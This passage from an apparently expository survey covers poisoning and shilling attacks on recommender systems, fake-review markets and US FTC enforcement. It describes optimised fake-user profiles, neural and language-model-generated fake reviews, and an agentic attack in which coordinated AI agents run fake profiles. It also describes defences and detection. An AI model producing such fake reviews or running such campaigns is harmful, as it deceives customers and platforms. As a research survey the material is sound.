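The results fit this difference. With 100 AverageBots, predictions for the promoted films rose by 1.30 stars under the user-user method and 0.47 under the item-item method. Lam and Riedl also found that the number of the 22 promoted films in a typical user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.5 under the user-user method, but stayed below one in all the promotion attacks under the item-item method. RandomBots that tried to *demote* films under the item-item method made the site recommend those films more than three times as often. The attacks barely changed the system's overall accuracy, so an operator who monitored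 only accuracy would probably miss them.

The 100 fake users equaled only 1.3% of the number of real users, but they supplied about a quarter of all the ratings in the attacked data because each one rated all 3,404 films. A real user rated 134 on average. Lam and Riedl made the fake users rate everything because the user-user method discounts similarity between people with few films in common. They did not try to reduce the effort the attack required or make it hard to detect.

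### Profiles made by optimisation

Later researchers limited the number of ratings and calculated which ones to use. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) let the attacker add a fixed share of fake users, each rating at most B items within the permitted range. The attacker maximises an objective such as the total predicted rating of certain items. The objective can also include a penalty for disturbing other recommendations, and a variant makes the fake users resemble real ones.

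The attacker in this threat model knows the recommender's algorithm and its settings. Li and colleagues admit that complete knowledge seems extreme but defend it as a test of the worst case.

Tang and colleagues drop the knowledge of the model but keep the knowledge of the data, since sites such as Amazon publish their users' ratings. The attacker trains a substitute recommender and solves two problems, one inside the other:

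minimise L(R_θ), where θ = the model trained on X and X′

X is the real data, X′ holds the fake rows, and R_θ is the trained model's predictions for real users. The loss L falls as the target item rises in those predictions. The attacker fills in the fake rows, trains the substitute model, measures how well the target item does, then adjusts the rows and trains again. Earlier methods' calculations left out how the fake rows change the model during training, which made their attacks weaker.

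The team tested this on check-ins by 13,100 users at 14,000 venues, taken from Gowalla, a social network where people recorded the places they visited. The attacker added 131 fake users and chose which venues each had visited, a total of 1.8 million yes-or-no choices. The table shows the share of real users whose top 50 included at least one of five promoted venues, before and after the attack.

| Recommender under attack | Most popular 5% of venues | Less popular half of venues |
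|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same type as the substitute) | 10.1% → 14.1% | 0.05% → 1.8% |
| NCF | 11.8% → 12.5% | 0.2% → 1.8% |
| Mult-VAE | 9.6% → 16.8% | 0.3% → 1.1% |
| ItemCF | 15.0% → 25.5% | 0.7% → 1.9% |

The attack transferred to recommenders of quite different designs, unlike Xiang and colleagues' shifted points, which did not transfer to different designs. Tang and colleagues suggest that the fake users pull the promoted venues closer to real users in the models' internal representations, regardless of how each model measures closeness.

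They count weakness on unpopular items as a limitation. The gains there are mostly smaller in percentage points, but an unknown venue that goes from one user in 2,000 to one in 55 has seen about a 36-fold increase, and unknown sellers may have the strongest reason to cheat.

Their other limitation is that the fake users are detectable. Inside Mult-VAE, the fake users formed a suspicious cluster, so a site that identified a few of them could look for the rest nearby. They did not stand out inside the model used to create them, and they visited venues about as popular as those real users visited.

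### Machine-written reviews

Fake ratings alone may not be enough for an attacker on sites where people also read the reviews. Attackers have traditionally hired many people online to write fake reviews, a practice researchers call crowdturfing. Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, replaced these writers with a neural network trained on text. The network generated a general review, and a second step changed some of the words to suit the business. The resulting Yelp reviews passed the best statistical detectors of the time.

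Automation also removed a warning sign, since hired writers tend to post in bursts, while a program can spread its reviews over weeks. Yao and colleagues found that their network lost some patterns of human writing during training and generation, and that a detector could look for this loss. That defence depended on the weaknesses of 2017 networks, so it may not carry over to text from current language models.

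*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes a simpler method. It uses one complete review as a seed, generates many variations and discards those that do not express the intended opinion.

Researchers have since worked on making the whole profile convincing. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) combines fake profiles with review text from a language model that first looks up relevant material. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, address recommenders that use information besides ratings, so a fake user's other details have to fit too. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* that most earlier attacks either promoted an item strongly or used fake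 users who behaved realistically, but not both. They use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce fake users that behave realistically and still promote the item strongly.

The newest of these attacks, described in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), uses a team of AI agents. A coordinator directs worker agents that change roles and adapt during the campaign. With the same number of fake profiles, the attack promoted items more than earlier attacks did, disturbed other recommendations less and made typical detectors less effective.

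Defenders use language models too. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first screens users' behaviour with checks that need little computation, then uses a language model to assess, from titles and descriptions, whether the items a suspicious user chose make sense together. A fake user who combines popular items with an unrelated target might pass a check on ratings but fail this one. The method worked against six kinds of attack and against other, previously unseen attacks.

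### The same choice in graphs

A rating matrix is also a graph in which users and items are nodes and each rating is a link between them. Researchers who attack graph neural networks have had the same dispute about what an outsider can change.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) changed existing links and the features of existing nodes so that a network misclassified a target. In a graph of scientific papers linked by citations, changing a link would mean rewriting the reference list of a published paper. An outsider can hardly do that, but can write a new paper and cite anything in it. Node injection attacks similarly add new nodes and link them to existing ones.

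The restriction does not necessarily make the attacker weaker. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove that node injection can do more harm than changing existing links, because the attacker can choose everything about the new nodes. But attackers who use this freedom tend to create nodes that have little in common with their neighbours, and a defence that checks for similarity between neighbours can remove much of the threat. The fake users in Tang and colleagues' test had a comparable problem when they clustered together.

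Some of a new node's links are easier to create than others. A fake account on a social network can usually follow anyone, but it cannot make real people follow it back. A realistic threat model for node injection therefore has to specify the direction of the links as well as the number of new nodes.

### What the attacks assume, and the few live tests

| Study | Fake accounts | Activity per account | Knowledge | Data |
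|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl | 25 to 100 (0.3% to 1.3% of real users) | Every film | Published averages | Stored film ratings |
| Li and colleagues | A fixed share of real users | At most B ratings | The algorithm, its settings and the data | Stored ratings |
| Tang and colleagues | 131 (1% of real users) | Any set of venues | All or part of the data, but not the model | Stored check-ins |
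| Yao and colleagues | Not the focus | Written reviews | Existing public reviews | Stored Yelp reviews |

On a site with 100 million users, a budget of 1% would mean a million fake accounts. Promoting one item to a small group of users might take far fewer, though none of these experiments establishes how many. A real site can also require a phone number, a purchase or a test that is hard for programs to pass. Lam and Riedl included such obstacles in the effort and expense of an attack in 2004, but left them out of their experiment.

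Two older studies tested attacks on real websites, not just stored data. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, made it look as though the same people had viewed unrelated items on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, added false activity to real users' histories on YouTube, Amazon and Google, which changed what those users saw. Changing a real user's row usually takes write access or a stolen password, but this attack needed neither. However, it could only add entries, and the sites have had more than a decade to respond.

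### The market for reviews

People deceived these systems long before researchers optimised fake user profiles. Lam and Riedl mention that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to quoting nonexistent film critics, that Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice, and that eBay users bought good feedback from one another.

For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, identified the products on offer and tracked those products on Amazon. Typically, a recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund from the seller. The products were of many kinds, and some already had many reviews and high ratings.

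Purchases of fake reviews coincided with a clear but short-lived rise in a product's rating and number of reviews. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect on sales, which was large. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products. This suggests most of the products were of low quality and that the fake reviews had misled customers.

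Unlike the fake users in the academic attacks, these reviewers are real people with real accounts, shopping histories and genuine purchases. Only their opinions are paid for, so a detector trained to recognise invented profiles could easily miss them. The sellers also did not need a substitute model, since five-star ratings for their own products were the obvious thing to buy. This supports the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers choose the easiest method that works.

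Amazon reported that it blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022 and more than 250 million in 2023. These totals depend on how Amazon defines and detects fake reviews, and they exclude fake reviews that Amazon didn't detect.

### The US rule and its enforcement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule against fake reviews in August 2024. According to the FTC's 2024 announcement, businesses may not write, sell or buy reviews by people who do not exist, including AI-generated ones, or by people who never used the product. They also may not pay for reviews on the condition that the reviews are positive or negative, or hide reviews because they are negative and present the rest as if they were all the reviews. The rule took effect that October, and knowing violators face civil penalties of more than $53,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's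 *Seeing Stars* (2026).

Enforcement began slowly. By December 2025, the FTC had sent ten warning letters and alleged a violation in one case, against a company called Growth Cave, DLA Piper (2025) reports. That month it also withdrew an earlier order that had banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a review generator. According to Hogan Lovells, the order followed FTC allegations that some subscribers had used the tool to produce tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC concluded that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the ban burdened innovation. Businesses that post invented reviews still violate the 2024 rule, regardless of the tool they use.

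Two larger cases followed in 2026. In April, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews that its employees had written. Bots with invented profiles also praised the products on Facebook and Instagram. The FTC announced a final order with a $4 million judgment, of which the company and its owners must pay $750,000 because they cannot afford the rest. In May, the US government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service. According to Inside Privacy, the complaint alleges that the company invented local repair firms and filled their listings with reviews from staff, relatives and paid writers.

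In a broader settlement in November 2026, the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over allegations that include misleading customers about delivery times, cotton and reviews, D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*. The order bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein does not admit liability.

TruHeight's reviews appeared on its own website, and a retailer that hides bad reviews does so on its own site. Both businesses control the record, so they have the write access that outside attackers lack. In the earlier example, deleting seven one-star ratings had the same effect as adding 20 false ratings. A threat model that excludes edits as unrealistic is reasonable for an outside seller but wrong for a site that sells its own goods.

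None of these cases involved optimised profiles. They involved reviews and star ratings shown to customers, and are not evidence that anyone has used the academic methods to manipulate personalised recommendations. A well-made campaign of that kind would be harder for investigators to recognise than thousands of reviews written by a company's staff.

### Where the comparison with LiDAR breaks down

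Most fake-user attacks are poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, while most LiDAR attacks are evasion attacks, which fool a model that is already trained. A false rating stays in the data and can influence every later version of the model, whereas a LiDAR attacker has to keep firing a laser at a particular car. A collision can't be undone, but a site can delete fake accounts months later and retrain its model.

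The motive is also much clearer. Tang and colleagues cite a report that one extra star can raise a seller's revenue by 5% to 9%, and nobody has an equivalent figure for attacks on LiDAR. If revenue rises in proportion to the rating, the 0.2 stars in the earlier example would add 1% to 1.8%, which a seller can compare with the price of 20 reviews. Defenders can then aim to make the attack unprofitable rather than impossible, as Yao and colleagues propose.

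The largest difference is in what makes a perturbation plausible. A LiDAR point has to lie on one of the sensor's rays, whatever software the attacker uses. Ratings have no such physical constraint. A user who rates all 3,404 films is very unlikely, but not impossible, and the boundary between odd and fraudulent depends on how real customers behave and write. Language models have made convincing text easy to produce, which shifts that boundary in the attacker's favour. The platform can counter this, for example by accepting reviews only from buyers, but the refunded purchases on Amazon also meet that condition.

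People also read reviews, so a fake one has to convince customers as well as software. The attacker is therefore constrained by how the review looks to a person, which is not the case with a LiDAR scan.
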